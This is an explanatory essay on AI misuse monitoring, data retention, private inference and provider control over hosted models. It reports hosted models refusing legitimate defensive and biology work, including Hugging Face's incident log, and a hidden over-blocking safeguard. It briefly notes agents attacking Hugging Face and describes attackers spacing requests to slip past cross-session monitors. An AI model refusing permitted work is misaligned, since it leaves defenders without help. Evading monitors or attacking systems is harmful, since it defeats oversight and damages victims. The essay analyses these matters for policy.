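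Resellers send many people's requests through one account. The reseller in the smallpox-family case served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A provider that bans such an account may cut off harmless customers along with the dangerous one, and it may never learn who any of them were. Customers, in turn, may not know which model they are using. Anthropic says that the Chinese developer Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, while its customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi models.

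Evidence of misuse is also divided when cloud companies host the models. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Microsoft employee Singh (2025) explained that Azure stores prompts for up to 30 days and that OpenAI can't access them. If Microsoft has approved a customer for modified abuse monitoring, it doesn't store their prompts or have people review them. Data that Anthropic requires customers to retain on Amazon's Bedrock or Google's cloud also stays with those companies. Cloud companies can run their own checks, but if a fraudster used Azure for the delivery notices and OpenAI directly for the payment page, neither Microsoft nor OpenAI would see the whole scheme unless they shared what they found.

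People can also split their work between models. One China-based developer of military targeting software used Claude alongside a model running on an internal network. Anthropic could study the Claude sessions and share its findings with other companies, but it couldn't monitor requests to the private model.

A government may have a hosted model installed on a closed network to keep secret material from outsiders. If no logs leave that network, the provider can see about as little of the model's use as the developer of a downloaded model can. The provider may still have more influence than that developer, because the government depends on it for updates and has signed a contract with it. OpenAI's advance review of national security uses matters more on such a network, since it may be the company's only chance to judge the government's purpose for itself.

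## What monitoring costs in privacy, and designs that reduce it

A provider that wants to catch misuse spread across several requests has to store customers' conversations for a while, or have someone else store them. Nearly all of those conversations are harmless, and many contain things people wouldn't want a stranger to read. A month of the furniture shop's chatbot logs would include customers' addresses, the days when nobody will be home, and occasionally personal details such as a couple's separation.

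### Who can reach stored conversations

The provider's own staff are the most obvious readers of customers' material. Providers limit their access with approvals and logs, but customers mostly have to trust that the limits work. For some customers even a careful reviewer is a problem, because the law or a contract restricts who may see the material. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports as examples. A law firm that let an outsider read a client's file could be in breach of its duties even if the outsider did nothing with the information.

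Intruders could also steal stored conversations. In 2026, attackers broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company at the centre of the AI industry. Anthropic undertakes to notify business customers of a breach in line with their agreements, which helps them respond but doesn't get the data back. Deleting conversations before a break-in is the only certain way to keep intruders from taking them.

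A court can require a provider to keep user data that it would normally delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and it and other publishers later argued that OpenAI was losing evidence by deleting users' chats. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to stop deleting output logs, including chats that users had asked it to delete, which it normally removed within 30 days. OpenAI objected, and its duty to preserve new logs ended in late September. For more than four months, a very large number of people with no part in the lawsuit could not have their conversations erased.

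The order applied to ordinary users of ChatGPT, paying or not, and to ordinary API customers. OpenAI said that it did not affect ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans, or API customers with zero data retention, for whom there were no logs to preserve. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on LessWrong, notes that the lawsuit also compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million existing user chats. OpenAI was allowed to remove identifying details first, but people often identify themselves in what they write, and no software will find every instance.

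Police can demand stored conversations under a legal order, and a provider can also report them voluntarily. Canadians began debating how readily providers should do so after an attacker killed eight people, most of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about violence. Its staff had discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, but the company decided the case did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. It contacted the police only after the shooting.

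Canadian ministers demanded an explanation. OpenAI loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police and told the government it would have reported the account under the new criteria. It also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban. Nobody can say whether a report in June would have prevented the attack, since the police already knew the household from earlier mental health calls. But it would have given them a reason to look again.

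If a company lowered its threshold for referring conversations to the police, most referrals would concern novelists, angry teenagers and people in distress, because very few people who write about violence to a chatbot go on to commit it. A police visit can go badly for any of these people. Some would stop confiding in the chatbot, including a few it might have persuaded to seek help. A high threshold spares all these people but leaves the company's staff to guess which threats are real. Under either threshold, someone at the company must be able to read the conversation, and the newest privacy designs prevent that.

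### What zero data retention leaves out

Until June 2026 a business could avoid most of these risks by getting zero data retention from its provider. A court can't order a provider to hand over logs that don't exist. The "zero" needs some qualification, though, as OpenAI's terms for its API show:

- If a customer sends the same long text repeatedly, OpenAI can reuse earlier calculations on it. The stored calculations are encrypted and can stay on the machine for up to 24 hours.
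- If a customer runs a long job in the background, OpenAI stores the answer for about ten minutes so that the customer's software can collect it.
- File uploads and fine-tuning fall outside the arrangement. If the furniture shop fine-tuned a hosted model on its old customer letters, the uploaded letters would normally stay with OpenAI until the shop deleted them or they reached an expiry date it had set.
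- If the model sends data to another company's tool, that company's rules on storage apply.

Most of these gaps are technically necessary, and none of them leaves a month of readable conversations in storage. A customer that has promised its own clients that nobody stores their data would still need to know about the gaps.

### The 30-day rule and its revision

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic ended zero data retention for its Mythos-class models, which include Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It would store prompts and answers for 30 days, or longer if a safety investigation or the law required it. The rule also applied on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so customers couldn't avoid it by buying access there. The change affected only organisations that had zero data retention. Nothing changed for consumers because, as Anthropic explained, it already stored their conversations.

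Anthropic's main reason was that software can't spot misuse spread over several sessions and accounts if it discards each exchange after checking it. The company also pointed to thefts of business customers' credentials, which are hard to detect without a record of each account's usual behaviour.

This is a good argument for storing conversations for some time, but it doesn't settle how long. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the company refers to "a meaningful period of time" and never argues for 30 days in particular. If an attacker sends one step of a divided task every five days, a 30-day store holds about six steps and a seven-day store holds one or two. An attacker who waits 31 days between steps never has two in the store together. Longer storage catches slower attackers, but there is no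 obvious point at which to stop extending it. Thirty days was already Anthropic's limit for ordinary API logs, so the company may have chosen it partly for convenience.

Anthropic wrote in a company report that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero ..." and could threaten its business, especially if competitors did not follow, according to Rachel Metz's Bloomberg story *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

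Both predictions came true within three months. Many large customers, particularly in regulated industries, accepted the security argument but had rules of their own that made the models difficult to use. To let Anthropic hold sensitive data, a bank would have to notify its customers, change its contracts and satisfy internal requirements on how outside companies store and audit such data. Such a company could fall back on the latest Opus, a weaker model to which Anthropic did not extend the rule, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

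On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, but said it could look for them without giving its staff access to the content, and so could keep offering zero data retention. Without naming Anthropic, it said that some recent releases had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content. Axios made the comparison in its headline, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

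The next day Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote on X that the company had been working with more than 100 customers on its own system, according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*. Anthropic announced the system on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention after all, and Anthropic later added Fable 5.2. This arrangement covers customers' internal applications. Real-time classifiers still check every request, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if it detects misuse.

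That interim arrangement fits poorly with the June argument that monitoring across sessions was essential for these models, since Anthropic did without it for some of their largest users for months. The company may have judged that a bank it already knows is a much smaller risk than an anonymous account, which seems reasonable, but then it could have made the same exception in June.

On 23 November Anthropic began to release an early version of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Most of the data retention requirement remains, because somebody still has to store the prompts and answers for 30 days, but customers can now do it themselves. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* had described the September announcement as the end of the requirement.

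### How the two systems work

Take a bank whose programmers use Fable 5.2. With every option of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards switched on, a request goes through these steps:

1. The bank sends the request, and Anthropic's real-time classifiers check it as they would any other.
2. The prompt and the answer go into the bank's own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, encrypted with keys that the bank holds. The bank's own rules decide who can open the files, and its own audit log records who does.
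3. Anthropic's software, which the cloud company runs, scans the stored data from time to time. It looks for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials.
4. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, the bank receives an alert with details of the conversations concerned. Anthropic receives an alert too, but can't open the related data.
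5. The bank's staff read the conversations and decide what to do.

Jon Turow, who runs safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the scans last 15 minutes. How often they run and how many days of traffic each one compares matter more. If a scan compared only the latest day's traffic, storing 30 days of it would help the bank's investigators afterwards but do little to detect a slow attack. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic has not said how many days each scan covers. Anthropic may have good reason to keep this secret, since an attacker who knew the figure could space out requests to avoid detection, but customers and outside experts then can't judge how much protection the scans give.

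Anthropic charges nothing for the system. The bank pays its cloud company for storage, which Turow expects to be an "immaterial" cost. The bigger expense is probably staff, because somebody at the bank has to read the alerts, and most of those may be false alarms.

OpenAI's system is similar and offers two places to store the data. In the version that keeps zero data retention, the bank stores the content on infrastructure it controls and has to meet some technical requirements. In the other, which OpenAI calls Private Retention, the content stays encrypted on OpenAI's infrastructure. In both versions, automated systems compare related interactions. If they find a risk, the bank gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category of activity and its severity. OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the account. The bank can investigate in its own records and can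 choose to send OpenAI some of the content to appeal or to help with an inquiry.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Private Retention with Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content lies | The customer's own cloud account, for 30 days | Storage that the customer controls | OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted |
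| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer | The customer, as OpenAI described the option in August |
| What reads the content | Anthropic's software, run by the cloud company | OpenAI's automated systems | OpenAI's automated systems |
| What the provider receives | An alert without the related data | The category and severity of the activity | The category and severity of the activity |
| Who investigates | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, who may share evidence with OpenAI | The customer's staff, who may share evidence with OpenAI |
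| Main exceptions | Each protection applies only if the customer opts in | OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse and has staff review them | The same images, and any human review that the law requires |

OpenAI's exception for images exists because US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and a person has to look at an image before the company accuses a customer. The other legal exception, for Private Retention, is harder to interpret. If only the customer holds the keys, OpenAI could hardly review the text on its own, even if the law required it. The exception may matter mainly for images, or when a court makes the customer unlock the files.

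OpenAI's Safety Retention is more intrusive. It lets the company withdraw zero data retention from a customer over severe risks, then store the content its classifiers flag and have staff read it. OpenAI must give written notice first, which is fair to honest customers but gives dishonest ones time to move their work elsewhere.

By late November, neither system had reached most businesses. Anthropic had only begun its release, and Private Safety Processing, which began rolling out in September, was open to a small group of companies with no date for the rest, according to the Russian-language report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from the two companies' own descriptions. No outsider has published figures on how much misuse either system catches, or on how its catch rate compares with that of a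 provider whose staff can read the logs.

### What safety is lost when the provider cannot read a flagged case

The loss is small for some kinds of misuse. If a thief steals the bank's API key, the bank wants to catch the thief at least as much as Anthropic does. Its staff also know which programmers work at night, so they may well settle the case faster than Anthropic could. The same is true of a dishonest employee, unless that employee reads the alerts.

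The design works much less well if the customer is the one misusing the model. A company that uses a model to write scam emails would receive a detailed notice that the software had detected it, while the provider would have only a category and a severity to decide whether to close the account. Since most flags on rare kinds of misuse are false even after a second check, closing accounts on that information alone would cut off many innocent customers. Asking for the evidence helps only if the customer agrees to share it, and an innocent bank might have to refuse because of its duty of confidentiality.

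In August, Sanchit Vir Gogia of the research firm Greyhound Research said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case and the vendor to keep the alert. Anthropic has since moved most of the way to OpenAI's position. Gogia thought the architecture was entirely feasible and that the difficult part was verification. In his view, zero data retention shifts the work of investigating to the customer but does not reduce it.

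Patterns that span several customers may also be harder to find. Anthropic argued for storage partly because some attackers use many accounts. Software that scans one bank's cloud account can compare all of that bank's sessions, but presumably not those of a second company that stores its data elsewhere. The provider could still compare the alerts from both, along with account details and usage statistics, which OpenAI's terms treat as separate from customer content. It could notice that two customers had triggered the same category in the same week, but not that they had used nearly identical prompts, which is how Anthropic found a network of search-engine spammers.

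Automated scans also look only for what people have set them to detect. Anthropic needed human investigators to understand the dating apps and to trace the platform behind the chikungunya application. Zero data retention kept the investigators from reading the platform's requests, so they had to reconstruct the operation from the evidence that remained.

If alerts contain only a category and severity, the provider can't help outsiders either. After the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic notified the organisations that the attackers had targeted, which it couldn't have done from an alert that read only "cyberattack, severe". A customer whose key was stolen could pass on the victims' names, but it has legal reasons to hesitate before disclosing that somebody used its account to attack them. A police referral of the kind people wanted in Tumbler Ridge would be close to impossible, because the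 company could report that something alarming had happened but not what.

How much this matters depends on who gets the stronger privacy. If only large companies with compliance departments get it, the provider loses little ability to catch misuse, because they were never the most likely source of deliberate misuse. Anthropic has said that some products built on Claude may offer zero data retention to eligible business customers, and that it is working to support more such products. This would put another company between the provider and the person typing, and leave the provider no content to check. Safety in these designs therefore depends heavily on the restriction to eligible customers, which both companies will come under commercial pressure to relax.

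### Private inference

Both systems deal with conversations after the model has answered. While the model is working, the prompt is normally readable on the provider's machines, and a determined insider could copy it. Private inference aims to hide the prompt and the answer from the company that runs the model, even during processing.

It does this with a trusted execution environment, a feature of some processors that keeps a program and its data in a protected area of memory that the machine's owner can't read. The exchange works roughly like this:

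1. The customer's software asks the machine to prove what it is running.
2. The chip calculates a short fingerprint of the software in its protected area and signs it with a secret key tied to the hardware. This step is called remote attestation.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a program it trusts.
4. If they match, it encrypts the prompt so that only the protected area can decrypt it.
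5. The model computes the answer inside the protected area and sends it back encrypted.

The technique is practical, at least on a small scale. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents a prototype that runs a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on hardware anyone can buy, an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip. The prototype lengthened each request by less than 10% of the time the graphics chip spent computing the answer. This figure excludes the slowdown from the secure hardware itself, which the researchers measured separately. The largest commercial models are far bigger and run on many chips, so the result doesn't show what private inference would cost OpenAI.

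Sam Altman announced on 25 November that some customers were testing OpenAI's version, and the project's leader said the company was acquiring more hardware for a larger release. According to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, the customers, the price or a launch date. Apple already uses a similar approach for Siri requests it handles in its data centres, and the LessWrong essay lists Google and Meta as other companies with working systems.

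According to the essay, a customer who uses private inference still has to trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse monitoring system, and the privacy guarantee is weaker than that of end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and the recipient can read a message. With private inference, the recipient is a model running on somebody else's computer. If the chip has a design flaw, or the manufacturer's signing keys leak, that computer could produce a convincing but false proof that it is secure.

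The fingerprint shows only which program is running. Somebody still has to inspect that program to know that it doesn't copy prompts to a hidden file, and has to inspect it again after every update, because each update changes the fingerprint. If a new jailbreak starts to spread on a Friday night and the provider rewrites its classifier by Saturday morning, customers must either accept the new version unexamined or keep using the vulnerable one until an auditor has looked at the update. The abstract of a talk by Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds these designs, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, lists software updates among their difficulties, together with trust boundaries, appeals and incidents.

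Abuse monitoring is a special case, because it has to send information out of the protected area. The amount can be small. If a monitor had 20 categories and five levels of severity, each alert could take one of 100 values, which is less than seven bits, or about as much information as one typed character. But even that little can be revealing. If a law firm's account triggers an alert for biological weapons, the provider has learned something about one of the firm's clients. A monitor with thousands of narrow categories would reveal much more, and customers would need to know the categories to judge how private the system was.

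If classifiers ran inside the protected area, they could still block a request under private inference while the model was answering it. Providers could also combine private inference with Private Safety Processing to look for patterns over time, as long as the customer stores the content or the protected software can decrypt it. But private inference would also prevent the provider from reading traffic as it passes. Under zero data retention, a provider that suspects a customer can start keeping flagged content from then on. Under private inference, it would first have to move the customer off the private system.

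### Why consumers get less

These protections are only for organisations. Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems both exclude consumer plans, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that zero data retention never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. A person who tells ChatGPT about an illness has less protection from OpenAI's staff, the courts and intruders than a bank that asks it to tidy a spreadsheet. The 2025 preservation order made the same distinction between consumers and organisations.

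In August 2025 Anthropic asked users of its consumer plans to choose whether it could train models on their conversations, and said it would keep the data for up to five years unless they opted out. Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*, a Greek summary of TechCrunch's report, adds that the change did not affect business customers. Anthropic listed better detection of harmful content among the benefits of taking part, but the five-year storage serves mainly to train models. It is also much longer than the 30 days of storage that Anthropic asked banks to accept for safety reasons.

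Small businesses' privacy options are closer to those of consumers than to those of banks. The furniture shop could apply to OpenAI for zero data retention, but it would need approval and would have to take responsibility for monitoring its own visitors for misuse. To keep its own logs, it would need a cloud account, a way to manage encryption keys and somebody to read the alerts, probably an employee with other duties. The shop's visitors have no say in these choices and may not know which company's model they are talking to.

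Providers have a safety argument for treating consumers differently from business customers. Anybody can open a consumer account under a new identity, as the developer of the life scientists' platform did after Anthropic's ban, whereas a bank is easy to find and could lose its contract. The new designs also depend on a customer who can investigate alerts for the provider. An individual can't do that, because they would be reviewing their own conversation.

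That obstacle applies to review after the fact. A provider could still store conversations for less time if no classifier has flagged them, or offer consumers private inference with the filters inside the protected area, much as Apple does for Siri. But Siri has far fewer abilities to misuse than ChatGPT, so Apple gives up less by not looking at conversations. OpenAI's project leader called the November test a first step towards private AI for everyone, but the company has set no date for offering it to consumers.

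## What monitoring costs in control

A provider that can stop misuse can also refuse legitimate work, change the model or switch it off. It has this power over its customers even if nobody reads their conversations, because the model runs on machines the customers don't control. In 2026, a company under attack, the users of a new model and the US military each faced limits set by someone else.

### Defenders locked out during an attack

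OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions during their attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and most of them failed. To find out which had succeeded, Hugging Face needed a model to go through the log, list the credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

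Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI in Beijing, on its own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that the attack data and stolen credentials never left its systems. Switching was easier for Hugging Face than it would be for most companies, because hosting open-weight models is its business. Bianco (2026) points out in *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco Talos, that most organisations couldn't get round a refusal at short notice. If somebody broke into the furniture shop's order system, the shop might get the same refusals and have no second model ready.

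Bianco says the refusals delayed the response, but it is unclear by how much. Hugging Face had already detected the attack when it began analysing the log, so the refusals probably did more to delay its understanding of the damage than to let the damage spread. However, a thief has longer to use stolen credentials if the company is slow to identify them.

Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own vetted and ready before an incident. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was blunter in an interview for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), saying that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code, or that get their accounts flagged, in the middle of an attack. Delangue runs a business built on open models, so he has an interest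 in publicising the refusals, but they did happen.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a milder case. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to allow the agency's work. A small firm with an ordinary account may not have a supplier that knows who it is and will make an exception, as the agency did.

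### What the figures on false refusals cover

Few figures show how often this happens, and the best-known one is easy to misread. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in slightly under 5% of sessions. SecurityBrief UK quotes a security practitioner who took this for a false-positive rate and saw significantly more blocks of legitimate prompts in testing. Anthropic's figure includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones. Both observations could be right, because the figure covers all customers, most of whom presumably never ask about security.

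If 50 of 1,000 sessions involved security work, and the safeguards triggered in 40 of those and 8 of the rest, the overall rate would be 4.8%, but the safeguards would interrupt 80% of the security sessions. These numbers are invented, but early complaints suggest that the real difference between security work and other work was large. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, as saying that Fable 5 rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", including requests to read a blog post. Another researcher found that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. Both are individual reports from the first days after release, and neither researcher measured a rate.

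A later figure has the same weakness. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, it expected the model's cybersecurity classifiers to intervene 85% less often than Fable 5's. MINT Research (2026) notes that this figure counts interventions, not mistaken blocks or harmful requests that got through. Opus 5 also came with a looser policy, which let users search source code for vulnerabilities but still restricted writing exploits, scanning compiled programs and testing systems by breaking into them. Neither the figure nor the policy shows whether Opus 5 would have read Hugging Face's log.

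Anthropic defended over-blocking in its August post on biology safeguards, saying that it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because refining the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. That is a reasonable trade for a programmer, who got a better model sooner. The over-blocking mostly affected biologists and security teams, who had no part in the decision.

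Anthropic has since tried to give defenders more help without giving everyone the same access. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it announced that security companies would build Mythos 5 into their own products. A customer might receive a list of suggested repairs but couldn't ask the model to write an exploit. Vetted defenders could already use Opus and Sonnet, another Claude model, with fewer blocks, through a programme that Anthropic has since expanded.

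Both measures favour organisations that prepare in advance. The attackers spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and a company that discovers a break-in on a Saturday can't wait for someone to approve its application.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic received the US government's directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter barred all foreign nationals from the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Since Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, it switched off both models that night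 for everyone, including Americans, whom the order didn't cover.

Older Claude models kept working. If the furniture shop's chatbot had run on Fable 5, the shop could have switched it to Opus, as long as someone was working that Friday evening to make the change. The damage was probably modest, because few customers could have come to depend on a three-day-old model. The same order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for two years would do far more harm.

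The government restored access in stages, first approving Mythos 5 on 26 June for a group of US organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The Commerce Department had dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic says it promised to give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and show them its threat reports before publication. Customers had no part in the talks that decided when they got their service back.

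Anthropic complied with the order but disagreed with it. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, although Anthropic had itself reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed lay behind the order. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. Most public information about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing it down.

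The power to withdraw a model quickly is still worth having. If the bypass had given attackers the full abilities of Mythos 5, most people would have wanted the model switched off that evening. OpenAI used this power when it rolled back its sycophantic version of GPT-4o. In June the government used it without a public explanation, and the affected customers could not contest the decision.

The episode also showed how much customers abroad depend on decisions in Washington. A French or Brazilian company that builds on a US model can lose it because of an American security concern, even if its own government sees no problem. Few countries could replace such a model with one of their own. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, of which 30 had the graphics chips that AI needs. The United States and China together had 49 regions with such chips, against 52 in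 the rest of the world. Gomes also cites an estimate that about three-quarters of the computing performance in large chip clusters is in the United States. Cheaper access doesn't remove this dependence, because a country that buys all its AI through foreign companies' interfaces still relies on those companies and their governments.

### The dispute over military use

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was about who decides what a model may do. The Department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025, and that July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed some uses forbidden to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

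In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the company on 24 February 2026. He said the Department had other vendors, who would never hold "any veto power" over it, and gave Anthropic three days to agree.

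Hegseth threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

In court, the government argued that Anthropic had too much control. Its filing warned that the company could disable its technology or alter the model's behaviour before or during military operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Axios reported in April that Anthropic had told a federal appeals court it had no visibility, technical ability or "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed a model. The government later backed away from its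 claim that Anthropic had back-door access, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company had no such access. The court's order also describes how Claude Gov differed from the commercial product.

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Department |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic safeguards | Detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and sometimes step in | Record a risk score for each prompt, and can't step in |
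| Anthropic's view of use | Anthropic can review flagged activity, subject to the customer's terms | Anthropic can't see the scores and has no direct view of use |
| Written limits | The general usage policy | Fewer limits, including the two in dispute |
| Means of enforcement | Blocking requests and closing accounts | The contract alone |

A developer has more influence before delivery, because it trains the model and could in principle train it to fail in certain situations. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them.

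A written restriction may be worth insisting on even if the provider can neither check nor enforce it. The Department is easy to find and has lawyers who read contracts, so it could plan around the limit. The restriction would do little against officials prepared to break the contract in secret.

The Department had a reasonable argument on principle. An elected government, unlike a software company, answers to voters and courts for how it uses force. Amodei accepted that the Department makes military decisions. Anthropic replied that it was describing what its model could safely do, and a manufacturer may decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

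Moving was not easy, however. In its complaint against the government, Anthropic described Claude as reportedly the only leading AI model on the Department's classified systems. The Pentagon planned to take six months to wind down its military use of Claude, according to The Washington Times (2026). The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had made its own agreement with the Pentagon, which the company said had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's. OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over it, saying that surveillance and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got". When there are few capable suppliers, a company and an agency can privately negotiate limits that affect everybody.

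On 27 August the district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had not given it a proper chance to respond first. The court did not decide who should set the limits on a military model, and it noted that the Department remains free to choose its supplier. In a parallel case, the federal appeals court in Washington had earlier refused to suspend the supply chain designation.

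### For and against provider control

The main arguments for leaving this power with providers are accountability and speed. Toh and Jain propose tiers of access in which only vetted organisations would get the most capable models, and every use would be traceable to someone responsible. This requires the provider to host the model, which also lets it fix problems for every user at once. Within three weeks of the directive, Anthropic had deployed a new classifier against the Amazon researchers' technique for all Fable 5 users.

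The provider, though, is accountable mainly to its own government, its investors and its largest customers, who may want different things from it. David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, said after the Hugging Face attack that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle. Weeks earlier, the same administration had forced Fable 5 offline because it thought the safeguards too weak. A company in that position has good reason to block too much. Anthropic's new classifier flagged more harmless coding requests and was in place when Hugging Face tried to analyse its log, but nobody has shown that it caused any of those refusals.

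A provider may also have a stake in what it forbids. Fable 5's hidden safeguard, for example, made the model less helpful with developing advanced language models, which is Anthropic's own business. Fortune (2026) reports that Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, suggested a different way to keep AI from rapidly improving itself. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. Anthropic may have had sincere safety reasons for its rule, but outsiders may not be able to tell a rule against dangerous AI research from a rule against competitors.

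Sacks calls the leading closed developers "already a duopoly" in revenue from AI models and accuses them of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That accusation goes further than the evidence described here, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI calls for a general ban on open weights. Concentration is a problem even without such a plan, because a customer who disagrees with one provider's rules may find similar rules at the only comparable alternative.

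### Open weights as a way out

A downloaded model avoids all three problems, because nobody can remotely refuse the user's requests, withdraw the model or change its permitted uses by revising a policy. Bianco calls this "operational sovereignty", meaning the final say over what one's own AI may do. He advises security teams to measure how often their hosted model refuses legitimate work and to keep a fallback for the tasks it won't do.

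The furniture shop wouldn't need its own servers to benefit. Several companies can host the same open-weight model, so if one dropped the model or changed its terms, the shop could move to another without redesigning its chatbot. Each host would still have some of a provider's power over the shop, but much less, because the shop could leave.

Hugging Face's defence still depended on a Chinese company, Z.AI, choosing to publish its model. Z.AI can't take back the copy, but it could stop publishing new models, and an old model becomes less useful as attackers get better tools. A government that worries about relying on American providers might not want to rely on Chinese developers either. Keeping a model ready also takes machines and skilled staff, which the shop would have to pay for even in years when nobody attacked it.

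Attackers have the same freedom. Delangue argues that attackers already ignore guardrails, so defenders need equal abilities. This argument is convincing for attackers who already have these abilities, but an open release also gives such tools to people who didn't have them. An unrestricted model would greatly help both a defender with an urgent log to read and the next person trying to break into a company like Hugging Face.

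### Notice, appeal, audit and published rules

Customers who stay with a hosted model need some protection against its provider. The simplest is notice, which tells a customer that a safeguard has acted and why. Anthropic first chose a hidden safeguard for AI development because users can probe a visible one, which must therefore be more robust and takes longer to build. Willison reproduces the company's apology, which called this "the wrong tradeoff" and promised a visible switch to another model and a stated reason for each refusal. Notice does help attackers learn where the limits are, but hiding a safeguard harms honest users, who can't correct a mistake they don't know about.

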